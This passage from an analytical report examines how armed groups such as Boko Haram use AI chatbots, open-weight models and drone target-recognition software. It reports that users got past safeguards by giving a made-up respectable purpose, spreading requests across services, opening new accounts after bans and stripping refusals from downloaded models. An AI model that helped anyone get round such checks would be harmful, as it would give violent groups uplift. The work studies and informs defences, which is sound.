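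The models refused fully in 57 per cent of cases. In another 15 per cent they gave a warning but still supplied the content, so counting warnings as refusals would have raised the refusal rate to 72 per cent. Around a third of all answers gave usable uplift. Of the 43 per cent that were not full refusals, roughly a quarter offered little more than a web search.

When the testers replaced an openly harmful purpose with a respectable one but kept the technical content of the request the same, compliance rose from 17 to 42 per cent. This suggests that many models rely on a stated purpose that users can easily make up. Developers cannot ignore the purpose, however, because researchers, journalists and aid workers have good reasons to ask about violence.

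The models also refused about 80 per cent of questions about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security and planning. The safeguards were therefore weaker in the areas where an established insurgency is more likely to want help. Such a group often has experienced bomb-makers already, and planning and security were among the main jobs of Boko Haram's AI teams.

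These averages are a weaker guide to the leading hosted services than the headlines implied, because 23 of the 27 models were open-weight. Two of those 23 were stripped models that complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. Leaving them out raises the rate of full refusals from 57 to about 61 per cent, assuming every model answered the same number of questions. Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, so whether a model was open or closed did not determine how well it refused.

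Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a "deliberately conservative floor" because real users can keep asking. That is probably right for a single question on a forbidden subject, but a longer conversation can also work against the user by giving the model more evidence of what they want. In a March 2026 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, one chatbot declined to say where to buy knives because of the "clear pattern" in earlier questions about revenge, school stabbings and a particular school (Gizmodo's *AI chatbots are mostly helpful when planning public acts of violence*). The Christchurch Call Foundation and Digital Public Square are now building a benchmark from whole conversations (Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*).

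A test conducted only in English also cannot show how often a model would help a fighter around Lake Chad, where many people speak Hausa or Kanuri, or how often it would wrongly refuse a nurse there. GIFCT (2025), an industry body that works against terrorist use of online platforms, lists gaps between languages and regions among the weaknesses of current moderation, along with the misclassification of lawful speech.

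### Why ordinary logistics questions get through

Besides repairing vehicles, an armed group has to estimate how much fuel a journey will take, translate messages and keep accounts. Aid agencies and traders in the same district ask for the same help, so the wording alone gives a model no reason to refuse. A provider that blocked such requests in north-eastern Nigeria would cut off several million civilians while only inconveniencing a few AI teams.

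Anthropic found a Russian procurement manager using Claude to find suppliers and draft orders for goods with both civilian and military uses. The company says such activity is particularly hard to identify because requests for quotes and searches for suppliers "seem individually mundane".

Better refusals will not help much in this "operational middle ground", as Juelich calls it in the Washington Examiner, because the questions are a problem only when certain people ask them. A provider has to work out who is asking from evidence other than the question.

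### Asking five services instead of one

Boko Haram's factions used six chatbots, so whether one model refuses a request matters less than whether they all do. Suppose a user puts the same request to five services, each of which refuses 57 per cent of requests independently of the others. The chance that all five refuse is 0.57⁵, or about 6 per cent, so the user would get an answer from at least one service about 94 per cent of the time. If each service refused 80 per cent of requests, as the tested models did on explosives, all five would refuse about 33 per cent of the time.

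These figures are too pessimistic because refusals are correlated across services. Developers train their models against similar lists of dangers, so every service will probably refuse a blatant request for help building a bomb, and every service may answer a vague question about planning. If half of all requests are blatant, with a 94 per cent chance of refusal at each service, and half are vague, with a 20 per cent chance, each service still refuses 57 per cent on average. But all five refuse about 37 per cent of requests, rather than the 6 per cent expected if refusals were independent. If the services always agreed, all five would refuse 57 per cent.

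The calculation also assumes that the services are equally strict, but they are not. In the March test, Claude discouraged violence in 76 per cent of cases, while two other services assisted in 97 and 100 per cent of responses (Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*). If a group can reach a service that refuses almost nothing, the strictness of the others does little to hinder it, although the stricter services may give better answers when they do comply. Tightening the most permissive popular service would therefore do more to prevent misuse than tightening the strictest one.

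A group that tries several services takes a risk, because each refused request leaves a record that the provider can connect to the account. The companies would have to share their records to see the whole pattern.

### Screening requests and answers

A classifier is a separate program that checks a request before the model answers it, or the answer before the user receives it. It can block an exchange even when the model would have complied. Anthropic recently introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, after finding that customers in China, Russia and Yemen had used Claude for weapons work. Its earlier safeguards had blocked many, but not all, of the requests in the Yemeni case.

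The best evidence of what classifiers can do comes from biology, where Anthropic has used them for longer. One researcher working on dangerous bird flu viruses used only the company's weakest models, because the classifiers blocked the work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical. The classifiers did not stop the research, but they reduced the help the researcher got. A similar reduction in the help available to an armed group's engineers would be worthwhile.

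In two other cases, which involved venoms and toxins with both medical and military uses, classifiers left the work largely unhindered. This was by design, since they target known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that in such technical fields "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", because it cannot reliably tell what the user intends. The company now favours reserving its most advanced biological capabilities for users it has vetted.

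Many people in war zones have legitimate reasons to ask about weapons. Deminers need to recognise munitions, surgeons need to know what a blast does to the body, and investigators need to identify fragments. A strict classifier will block some of their questions. Vetting could restore access for a large demining charity with a registered office and a legal department, but a volunteer team in a resistance-held part of Myanmar would struggle to pass, much as villagers there struggled with SpaceX's new rules.

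### Monitoring accounts

Classifiers usually assess a single exchange or conversation, so they can miss a purpose that becomes clear only over weeks. Account monitoring is meant to detect patterns over that longer period. It also lets investigators link accounts that share payment details or other traces.

Anthropic's investigators discovered the Yemeni cell this way. The cell was working on three weapons programmes, including a guided rocket and a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres. It test-fired the rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic places the cell in northern Yemen but does not name the organisation behind it, so the link to the Houthis depends on GNET's interpretation and on who controls that territory. The company found no evidence that the cell had fielded a working weapon.

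Monitoring caught these users only after they had received substantial help. In another case in the report, a small Russian team began writing software for attack drones in mid-May 2026. The report covers activity that Anthropic stopped by August, so the team had at most about three and a half months to work before then. The team used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work, which suggests that most of a weapons developer's activity may not stand out.

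Such cases are rare in published reports. Of the six conventional-weapons cases that Anthropic described, only the Yemeni one came from a civil war. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and listed state influence campaigns, scams and cyberattacks as the typical uses. GNET thinks extremists appear less often partly because they lag well behind cybercriminals in using AI. That may be true, but companies can report only what they detect, and a team that asks about engines and troop numbers from an account registered abroad is much harder to spot than a customer designing a missile.

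Providers also see only their own part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that hostile users may turn to different models at different stages of their work. Some business customers use services that keep no record of their conversations, and GIFCT notes that protecting users' privacy can reduce a company's ability to monitor them. Heath proposes a channel for AI companies and governments to share signs of terrorist misuse.

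More intensive monitoring would bring many false alarms, because armed groups make up a small share of users. Suppose a service has a million users in a region, 100 of whom work for an armed group. A system that caught 90 of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else would flag about 10,000 accounts, more than 99 per cent of them by mistake. Journalists who interview rebels and aid workers who negotiate at checkpoints would probably be among those flagged. Human reviewers can correct these errors, but only if the company employs enough people who know the war and its languages.

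### Bans and second accounts

Closing an account immediately ends the user's access through it and costs the company almost nothing, but users often come back. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude. The operator had access again within days and was using fresh identities within weeks. When Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that served the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. OpenAI has also described a Russian influence operation that returned after a ban.

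An armed group has less money than Alibaba but needs far fewer accounts. Boko Haram's AI teams had other services to turn to, so a single ban would probably have delayed them by a few days. A ban can do more when a group depends on one product for a long project, but the group still keeps what it has already received. The Yemeni cell had built simulation tools that ran offline, and it kept them after Anthropic closed its accounts.

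Wrongful bans are a smaller problem than limiting a whole country's access, because each ban affects one account and Anthropic lets customers appeal. But people in poor areas often share accounts, as they share Starlink terminals, so one person's questions could make a whole office lose access.

### Telling the authorities

Companies can also pass what they know to the police or an intelligence service. The clearest example of how they decide whether to do so comes from a peacetime crime. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Bloomberg revealed in *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier but had not told the police. An automated system had flagged the account, and about a dozen employees had reviewed the posts, according to *Closing the Reporting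 Gap* (Van Dort, 2026). OpenAI told the Canadian government in a letter that it had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules required for a referral.

The attacker had also opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooting. The company has since promised to report credible threats even when the user names no target or time (Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*). The Logic reported that OpenAI told Canada it would refer the banned account to the police under the new rules.

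The new threshold suits a lone attacker in a country with a trustworthy police force. In a civil war, the local authorities are usually a party to the conflict. If a provider reported a resistance fighter in Myanmar to the police, it would be giving information to the military government, and a mistake could get a civilian killed. In northern Yemen, the Houthis themselves are the authorities. Companies therefore have to report to a foreign government or another outside body, which may be unable to act quickly on the ground. Anthropic says only that it shared information about the Yemeni cell with "public- and private-sector partners".

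### Whether safeguards have improved since 2024

AI companies responded to Juelich's study by saying their safeguards had improved greatly since 2024. ASIS International calls this debatable, citing the refusal rate reported by Tech Against Terrorism and the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test. It also cites a study by the Future of Life Institute, a research and campaign group, which found that the companies' safety commitments had mostly eroded since 2025.

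The two tests show that safeguards still failed often in 2026, but they cannot show a trend without comparable results from 2024. The study of commitments measures what companies promise, not how their models behave. A 2024 academic test put 2,250 requests about terrorism and extremism to five platforms, and Heath reports that safeguards failed at a meaningful rate. But its questions and models differed from those in the later tests, so the scores are not comparable. To measure a trend, someone would have to put the 2024 questions to today's services, and even then the models might do well only because developers had trained them on the published examples.

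Some evidence favours the companies. After the March test, Google and OpenAI said that they had already replaced the models involved, which shows how quickly such results go out of date. Among the operations in its September report, Anthropic found only one misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and it involved copying a model's abilities. All the weapons work used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Stronger safeguards may explain this, but the newest models were available for only part of the period, and Anthropic could count only the misuse it had detected. The leading companies probably block more requests for help with weapons now than they did in 2024, but there is much less reason to think that they have become better at recognising insurgents who ask about ordinary subjects such as trucks.

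## Models that anyone can download

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot monitor their use or cut off their access. This would probably appeal to armed groups that worry about leaving records with an American company, but they would have to supply their own computer, electricity and technician.

### From publication to a working copy

A developer publishes an open-weight model by uploading its files to an online repository such as Hugging Face, usually with a licence attached. TechInformed reports that Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model under a custom licence that lets others run it on their own infrastructure. Moonshot could sue a cloud company that broke the licence, but an insurgent can ignore it. Other people soon copy the files to more sites and to private disks, so deleting the original no longer removes the model.

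Who can use a model depends partly on its size. The memory needed to hold a model's weights is the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes up. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which at two bytes each would fill 5.6 terabytes, far more than any ordinary computer can hold in working memory. Engineers can shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely (quantisation), usually with a modest loss of quality. At half a byte per weight, K3 would need 1.4 terabytes. They can also train a much smaller model to imitate a large one (distillation). Users seldom have to do either themselves, because developers and volunteers publish small versions.

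The table gives rough requirements, assuming half a byte per weight. The figures for power and money are estimates.

| Where the model runs | Size of model | Memory for the weights | Power in use | Money | Who can cut the user off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | A few billion weights | 2–4 gigabytes | A few watts | A good phone | Nobody |
| Laptop with plenty of memory | Up to about 30 billion | About 15 gigabytes | 50–150 watts | $1,000–3,000 | Nobody |
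| Desktop with one gaming card | About 30 billion, but much faster | About 15 gigabytes | Up to about 800 watts | About $4,000 | Nobody |
| The group's own server | 700 billion to 2.8 trillion | 350 gigabytes to 1.4 terabytes | Several kilowatts to more than ten | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Nobody, after purchase |
| Rented server | The same | The same, at the rental firm | A laptop's | Tens of dollars an hour | The rental firm |
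| Another company's hosted service | Any | None | A phone's | Often a few dollars for a long task | The service |

Many companies run open-weight models for paying customers, so a person can use Kimi K3 without downloading anything. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) found that in August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many such companies, had open weights. A group that uses one of these services gets a strong model for very little money, but the company can keep records of the group's activity and close its account.

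The skill required also depends on the machine. Setting up a small model on a laptop is now about as hard as installing any other program, but a large one needs a technician who can spread it across several processors and keep them working. In a Mozilla survey of 1,411 developers, 27 per cent named the cost of infrastructure as an obstacle to using open models, 24 per cent maintenance and 23 per cent the complexity of deployment. Only 17 per cent said the models were not good enough. Those developers mostly build products for many users, so they face more of these problems than one technician with one laptop would.

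### What a group with little electricity could run

A group in the bush with a few laptops and some solar panels could run a model of up to about 30 billion weights. A good satellite connection can reach 100 megabits a second, at which speed the file would take about 20 minutes to download. A visitor could also bring it on a memory stick. The model would answer slowly on a laptop, but a team that passes written advice to commanders can wait a few minutes. The Islamic State's trainers had already supplied ISWAP with laptops, although outsiders don't know whether these had enough memory to run such a model.

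Such a model would be much weaker than the newest chatbots, but it could be as capable as the ones Boko Haram's factions learnt to use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has collected test scores for models small enough to run on one gaming card. One of them, a 30-billion-weight model that Alibaba released in July 2025, scored 71 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. That was higher than the scores of two leading chatbots from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o (49 per cent in May) and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (60 per cent in October). The small model would probably do worse on obscure facts, because it has less room to store them, and in languages such as Hausa and Kanuri, because developers have less training text for them.

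This suggests that access to a model is no longer the main constraint on a group that wants help repairing trucks, translating messages or reviewing a plan. A group that can keep a laptop charged can use a model of roughly 2024 quality for technical advice, and no later decision by a developer or a government will take it away.

Few armed groups could run the largest models themselves. The servers need steady power, cooling and spare parts, and they have to stay in one place, where an air strike can destroy them. The Houthis, who govern cities and have a state sponsor, could probably run such servers. Most other groups would have to rent a server or use a hosted service.

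### How far open models trail the frontier

Evaluators usually measure an open-weight model's lag as the time since a closed model first reached the same score. In the newest such measurement, from 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a general index of ability and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 93 days behind. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so a figure taken at release will be lower than the average. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

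Other measurements of general ability give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025, a lag of six months (CAISI (2026)). It had earlier put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. These results differ partly because each evaluator uses its own tests, and a model can be strong at programming but mediocre at other tasks.

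*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber skills in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warned that the narrower gap might not last, because two closed models had made unusually large jumps in April. Three months later, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the newest open-weight leader, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. These figures show no clear trend. Nearly all the lags fall between three and eight months, and those for general ability tend towards the lower end.

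Even if the lag stays at four months, the gap in ability widens when closed models improve faster. The lag covers only released models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. US rules on chip sales to China could also lengthen the lag, since most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

The second lag is the time between the release of a frontier model and the point when hardware that an ordinary person can buy can run an equally capable one. The best estimate is old, from August 2025, when Epoch AI found that one top gaming card, then priced under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. This lag includes the wait for an open-weight model. If it still held, a gaming computer in December 2026 could run models that matched the best from some date between December 2025 and June 2026.

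The lag is probably longer in practice. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, which inflates their scores. The most capable models have also improved quickly since then, partly through very large models. In September 2026 Mozilla reported that the best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the overall leader on a general index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. Mozilla did not convert these gaps into months, but a cautious planner might assume a lag of a year or somewhat more for demanding work, and less for answering questions.

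### Kimi K3 on a simulated network

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the most detailed public test of an open-weight model before the release of its weights. It appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot began offering the model as a hosted service and four days before the company planned to publish the weights. In the main exercise, the evaluators gave the model initial access to a simulated company network of about 20 machines and had it attempt a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

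K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. The most capable American models averaged step 28.5, and GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at such work in June, averaged step 11. Results varied a good deal between attempts, and K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten. The two best American models did so in six and seven attempts.

A second test used 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The evaluators measured how far each model could get towards taking control of the browser. K3 never took full control, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

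UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one because it had a deliberate path for the attacker, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The evaluators ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

The comparison measures the models' ability, not how much help a malicious user could get from them. The evaluators switched off the American models' outer safeguards, but ordinary customers get the versions with safeguards in place. K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks. For a malicious user, the gap in help is therefore smaller than the one between 17 and 28.5, and K3 may be more useful for some requests that a better model refuses.

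The more reassuring results, such as K3's failure in July, went out of date within a few weeks. Z.ai announced a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August, and by late September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete software attacks by itself. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and publishes no comparable open models, so they have an interest in the conclusion. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a separate test from October in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on the Firefox browser.

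Few armed groups have shown much interest in breaking into company networks. The K3 assessment matters for civil wars mainly as a dated measurement of how well a downloadable model can carry out a long task, though AISI warns against using cyber results to draw conclusions about other abilities.

### Safeguards that survive a download

People can remove the trained refusals from a downloaded model, producing what is known as a stripped model. GLM-5.2 resisted manipulation by its users better than other Chinese open-weight models had, but CAISI points out that someone who runs it on their own machine can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. Such a user also avoids classifiers that run outside the model, unless they access it through a company that applies them. Any remaining safeguards have to be applied before a model is published or by the companies that distribute it.

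Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. This should be harder to undo than training the model to refuse, because someone who removes the refusals gets only what the model already knows. It suits narrow subjects with a small specialist literature, such as enhancing pathogens. It does little to prevent the uses that former Boko Haram members described, because no developer could leave out engine repair, translation and basic chemistry and still have a product worth publishing. A group that already owns a manual can also get around the omission by giving the manual to the model and asking questions about it.

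Testing models before release gives governments and the public advance notice of what they can do. The Kimi K3 assessment did this, but only four days before the weights were released, and it tested the hosted version. CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 three weeks after the weights became public. Neither assessment could stop a release, and Moonshot then published K3. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the American government's voluntary scheme for reviewing new models does not so far cover open ones. A test is most useful if the developer has agreed beforehand on a result that would make it withhold the weights, and if the testers examine the model with its refusals removed, since that is the version a determined user will have.

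In a staged release, the developer offers a model to some users first and publishes the weights later. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to evaluate the model's safety and harden it (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part. The hardening apparently achieved little, since Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards.

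Two weeks is also a short time for defenders to prepare. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to its own Claude Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Early access helps because software companies can repair flaws before attackers learn of them. An army can do much less in advance to protect its bases from insurgents who plan better attacks, so staged release offers more protection to computer networks than to soldiers or villages.

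The last option is to place duties on the companies that store and run models. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, wants cloud firms, repositories and the companies that run open models for customers to share responsibility. He wants the companies that run the models to check customers who use stripped models on a large scale. This could work fairly well for the biggest models, since almost nobody can run them at home and the hosting company can cut a customer's connection. But it has the same weakness as SpaceX's controls on Starlink, because the company has to recognise the customer. Far more companies rent out computers than sell satellite internet, and one firm in a permissive country could serve everyone the others turned away.

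Repositories have less power. They can take down a stripped model, which makes it harder for casual users to find, but people who already have the file can keep sharing it. For models small enough to run on a laptop, no measure taken after publication reduces the risk much. AISI thinks several measures together could meaningfully reduce the risk, though none guarantees safety. Such a reduction is plausible for the largest models and for rare, specialised knowledge.

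### Hadley's argument about stripped models

Hadley expects terrorists to be drawn to frontier models that are stripped of their safeguards and run on private hardware. Sceptics argue that talk of an AI revolution in terrorism is overblown because terrorists prefer tools that are accessible, cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Hadley accepts nearly all of this, but argues that such models have exactly those qualities. He adds that they are hard to detect, because using them involves no account or records, and that no provider can withdraw them.

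The argument is stronger for small models than for the frontier models Hadley has in mind, because running a model of Kimi K3's size on private hardware is expensive and complicated. Hadley answers that size is only a logistical barrier, which disappears as soon as someone hosts a model stripped of its safeguards as a service. But the user then has an account with a provider again, and that provider can keep records, go out of business or be working for an intelligence agency. For now, only a rich group can have both a highly capable model and complete privacy. This objection will weaken with time, since a laptop will eventually run a model as good as today's frontier models.

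The known behaviour of armed groups also counts against Hadley. All six chatbots that Boko Haram's factions used were hosted services, although two of the companies behind them, Meta and DeepSeek, also published open-weight models. Broekaert and Clarke describe an August 2023 article in which a pro-Islamic State technology outlet explained how to use ChatGPT safely. In June 2025 the English-language magazine of the Islamic State's Afghan branch discussed the privacy of online chatbots and cautiously favoured one whose maker promises not to collect personal data. These Islamic State supporters worried about surveillance but still turned to hosted services.

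The likely reasons are that a hosted chatbot works on any phone and, for most of this period, was much better than any model a laptop could run. Boko Haram's teams also found refusals manageable, so they had little to gain from switching to a downloaded model.

Most of this evidence dates from 2023 to mid-2025, and small models have improved a great deal since, so it is weaker for 2026 than it looks. A group that runs a model offline leaves nothing for a provider to find, so outsiders would learn of this use only from a defector or a captured computer. Broekaert and Clarke, who are sceptical of most alarm about terrorists and AI, still name open models as one of two issues that counterterrorism agencies should not overlook.

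Hadley is probably right about what armed groups could fall back on, though wrong about what most of them use now. If hosted services became much stricter, groups would have a reason to switch to open-weight models, and some already have AI teams that could do the work. Open-weight models therefore limit what safeguards on hosted models can achieve. A provider can deny a group the newest abilities for some months, but it can't reduce the group's capabilities below those of the best model the group can run itself.

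### Who else depends on open models

Hadley does not want to stop the publication of weights, and many of the people with most to lose from a ban live in poor countries and war zones. A clinic in Sudan or Myanmar, where Anthropic does not offer Claude, can download an open model, and no company will cut off its access because of where it is. The clinic can use the model during a government internet shutdown, and patients' details never leave the building. An aid agency that interviews witnesses to a massacre has an even stronger reason to keep its notes off a foreign company's computers.

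Small models already work without a phone signal. According to Mozilla, East African farmers use one stored on their phones to diagnose disease in cassava plants from a leaf. A broadcaster in New Zealand has built speech models for Māori, which has almost no commercial market. Others could do the same for Kanuri or Karenni, whose speakers few companies have a commercial reason to serve.

Governments also gain from open models. A ministry can run one under its own laws, adapt it to local needs and keep it for as long as it likes. Open models can also be cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated an average cost of $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A poor state fighting an insurgency can therefore afford the same help as the insurgents, and it is more likely than they are to have a building with enough reliable power to run a large model.

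Models of ordinary ability provide most of these benefits, and most of the everyday help that an armed group would want. A rule that kept such models from insurgents would also have to keep them from clinics and ministries, and it would not affect copies already in circulation. The case for withholding weights is much stronger for a new model with an exceptional and dangerous skill, because few clinics need that skill and no copies are in circulation yet.

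## Target-recognition software for cheap drones

The AI that helps a cheap drone hit its target is far smaller than any chatbot and runs on the drone itself. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers it by radio, but the link often fails near the end of the flight, for example when a jammer near the target drowns out the signal or the drone drops behind a hill. Onboard software can then guide the drone to the target without the pilot. Both sides in Ukraine use such software, but there is no good evidence yet that insurgents or militias in a civil war do.

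### What the software does and what the pilot still decides

The fullest public account is CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from March 2025. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, wrote it after dozens of interviews. The software finds objects in the camera feed, sorts them into types such as trucks, people and buildings, and tracks them. Usually, the pilot flies the drone towards the target, selects it on the screen and hands over control. The software then keeps the target in view and steers towards it, correcting for wind and movement.

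Portable jammers protect an area of about 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle or position. In combat, the software can lock on to a target from about a kilometre away on average, so the drone no longer needs its radio link by the time it enters the jammed area.

This is much more limited than coordinating several drones or choosing targets without a human, although news reports often call all three "autonomous".

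| Function | What a person decides | What the software does | Use in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the flight | Which target to attack | Keeps the target in view and steers the last stretch | Both sides |
| Suggesting targets | Whether to attack a suggested target | Points out likely targets in the picture | Some newer drones |
| Coordinating a group | Which target the group should attack | Divides the attack among the drones | Routine in some Ukrainian units by 2025 |
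| Choosing targets | Where and when to launch | Finds, selects and attacks | No confirmed routine use |

The number of drones in an attack does not show whether they coordinate. In January 2024 the Houthis launched at least 18 one-way drones and three missiles at American ships. HSToday's *From Autonomy to Swarms* calls this a mass attack and reserves the word "swarm" for drones that communicate and work together.

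In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Ukrainian units had been using coordinated groups of drones for much of the past year. One operator designates a target, and the drones work out among themselves how to strike it. Kempkey and colleagues describe this as the first known routine use of swarm technology in combat. They also cite a researcher at RUSI, a British defence institute, who cautions that many people would expect a full swarm to have hundreds of drones moving together by themselves. Only six months before the newspaper's report, CSIS had described swarming as limited to small-scale experiments. The two accounts probably differ mainly in what they count as a swarm.

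### Why a small model is enough

A drone's vision model can be much smaller than a chatbot's model because it only has to find a few kinds of object in a picture, rather than deal with almost any question. It typically has a few million to some tens of millions of weights, while Kimi K3, the large open-weight model, has roughly 100,000 times as many. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) notes that models trained for such specific and predictable tasks need little processing power or memory and no connection to a data centre.

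Developers can also adapt existing models. Ukrainian engineers retrained publicly available models on footage from the front, as Breaking Defense (2025) reports. One Ukrainian company sells a camera and a small computer with the software already installed for $50 to $100. Skydio, an American drone company, first developed object tracking for consumer drones in 2014, partly to film athletes, and later adapted it for military use.

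Russia has used commercial hardware for the same purpose. Investigators found a computing board made by the American company Nvidia in the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that circles in search of a target and then dives into it). Russia has said that the Lancet uses AI to recognise targets. The discovery shows that a civilian processor reached Russia's arms industry and was suitable for a military drone, but it doesn't show how well the target recognition works.

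Chatbot safeguards therefore do not hinder this use of AI, because the developer of a vision model does not need an account with an AI company. Withholding the weights of new frontier models would not prevent it either.

The difficult part is keeping the software effective in a war. Both armies use inflatable tanks and camouflage to deceive it, and fog, snow and darkness make recognition harder. Developers have to keep retraining their models on recent footage. One manufacturer told CSIS that even fitting a finished system to a new type of drone can take several weeks to a month. Ukraine has many companies to do this work and an army that lets them train models on its data, but few armed groups have anything similar.

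CSIS reports that pilots can learn to use a drone with target-recognition software in as little as 30 minutes and at most a day, while ordinary FPV drones take long practice. A group would need considerable adoption capacity to develop this software but very little to use a finished product. The software is therefore likely to spread first as part of a device that someone else has built and tested.

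### Hit rates and failures in Ukraine

The most widely quoted figures come from CSIS, which reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. On average, a hit takes about seven drones at a 15 per cent success rate and fewer than two at 75 per cent. The software would then cost far less than the drones it saves.

DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) gives a similar increase, from 20 to 80 per cent, based on preliminary data for one brigade. The two sets of figures may not be independent, because CSIS interviewed the company that makes the system. Manufacturers and officers who favour a technology also have reasons to report its best results.

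The benefit also depends on the pilot's skill. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that missions with cheap FPV drones typically succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time. A pilot who already succeeds half the time would gain much less from the software than a less skilled one, since going from 50 to 75 per cent raises the success rate by only half. The software helps most where good pilots are scarce, as they are in nearly every armed group.

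Reports from the front are less favourable. In September 2025 Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, told Euromaidan Press (2025) that the share of drones hitting their targets was constantly falling. This is consistent with the CSIS figures, because most Ukrainian drones had no target-recognition software. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. But a pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" that handled moving targets badly.

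DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) describes what can go wrong on a single mission. Its reporter joined a crew near Pokrovsk flying an AI-equipped drone made by the German company Helsing. The motor did not start at first, and the drone had trouble connecting to its ground station. After take-off, clouds moved in, the pilot struggled to navigate, and the crew abandoned the flight. On its next mission, in better weather, the crew hit a truck.

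A sergeant in the unit said that Helsing's earlier drone model had also started badly but had since hit more than half of its targets in the area. Helsing said that too few of the newer drones had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment. Most of the problems on the failed mission came from the motor, the radio and the weather, and better target recognition would not have fixed them. The recognition software also could not distinguish destroyed targets from intact ones.

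The software probably raises hit rates substantially when the drone works and the target is large, but a fourfold increase is too optimistic as a general estimate. Jamming has still given Ukrainian pilots a strong reason to use it. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), one pilot says his crew could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away without such guidance.

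By January 2026, use of the software was spreading on both the Ukrainian and Russian sides. That month, Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) summarised a *New York Times* report on drones that sometimes completed the last seconds of an attack by themselves. A developer had earlier told Euromaidan Press, in *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, that both armies had the capability but did not use it widely. In September 2026, *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), by the Ukrainian news agency УНН, still concluded that AI could not fully replace the operator.

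### The claim about JNIM

*Violent Non-State Actors and Generative AI in Warfare*, published in Small Wars Journal in February 2026, stated that JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, "may already be employing offline AI machine learning" to improve its drone strikes. The article gives no evidence for this claim, which a reader could easily take to mean that JNIM's drones recognise their own targets. The article is mainly about faked recordings and images in Sudan.

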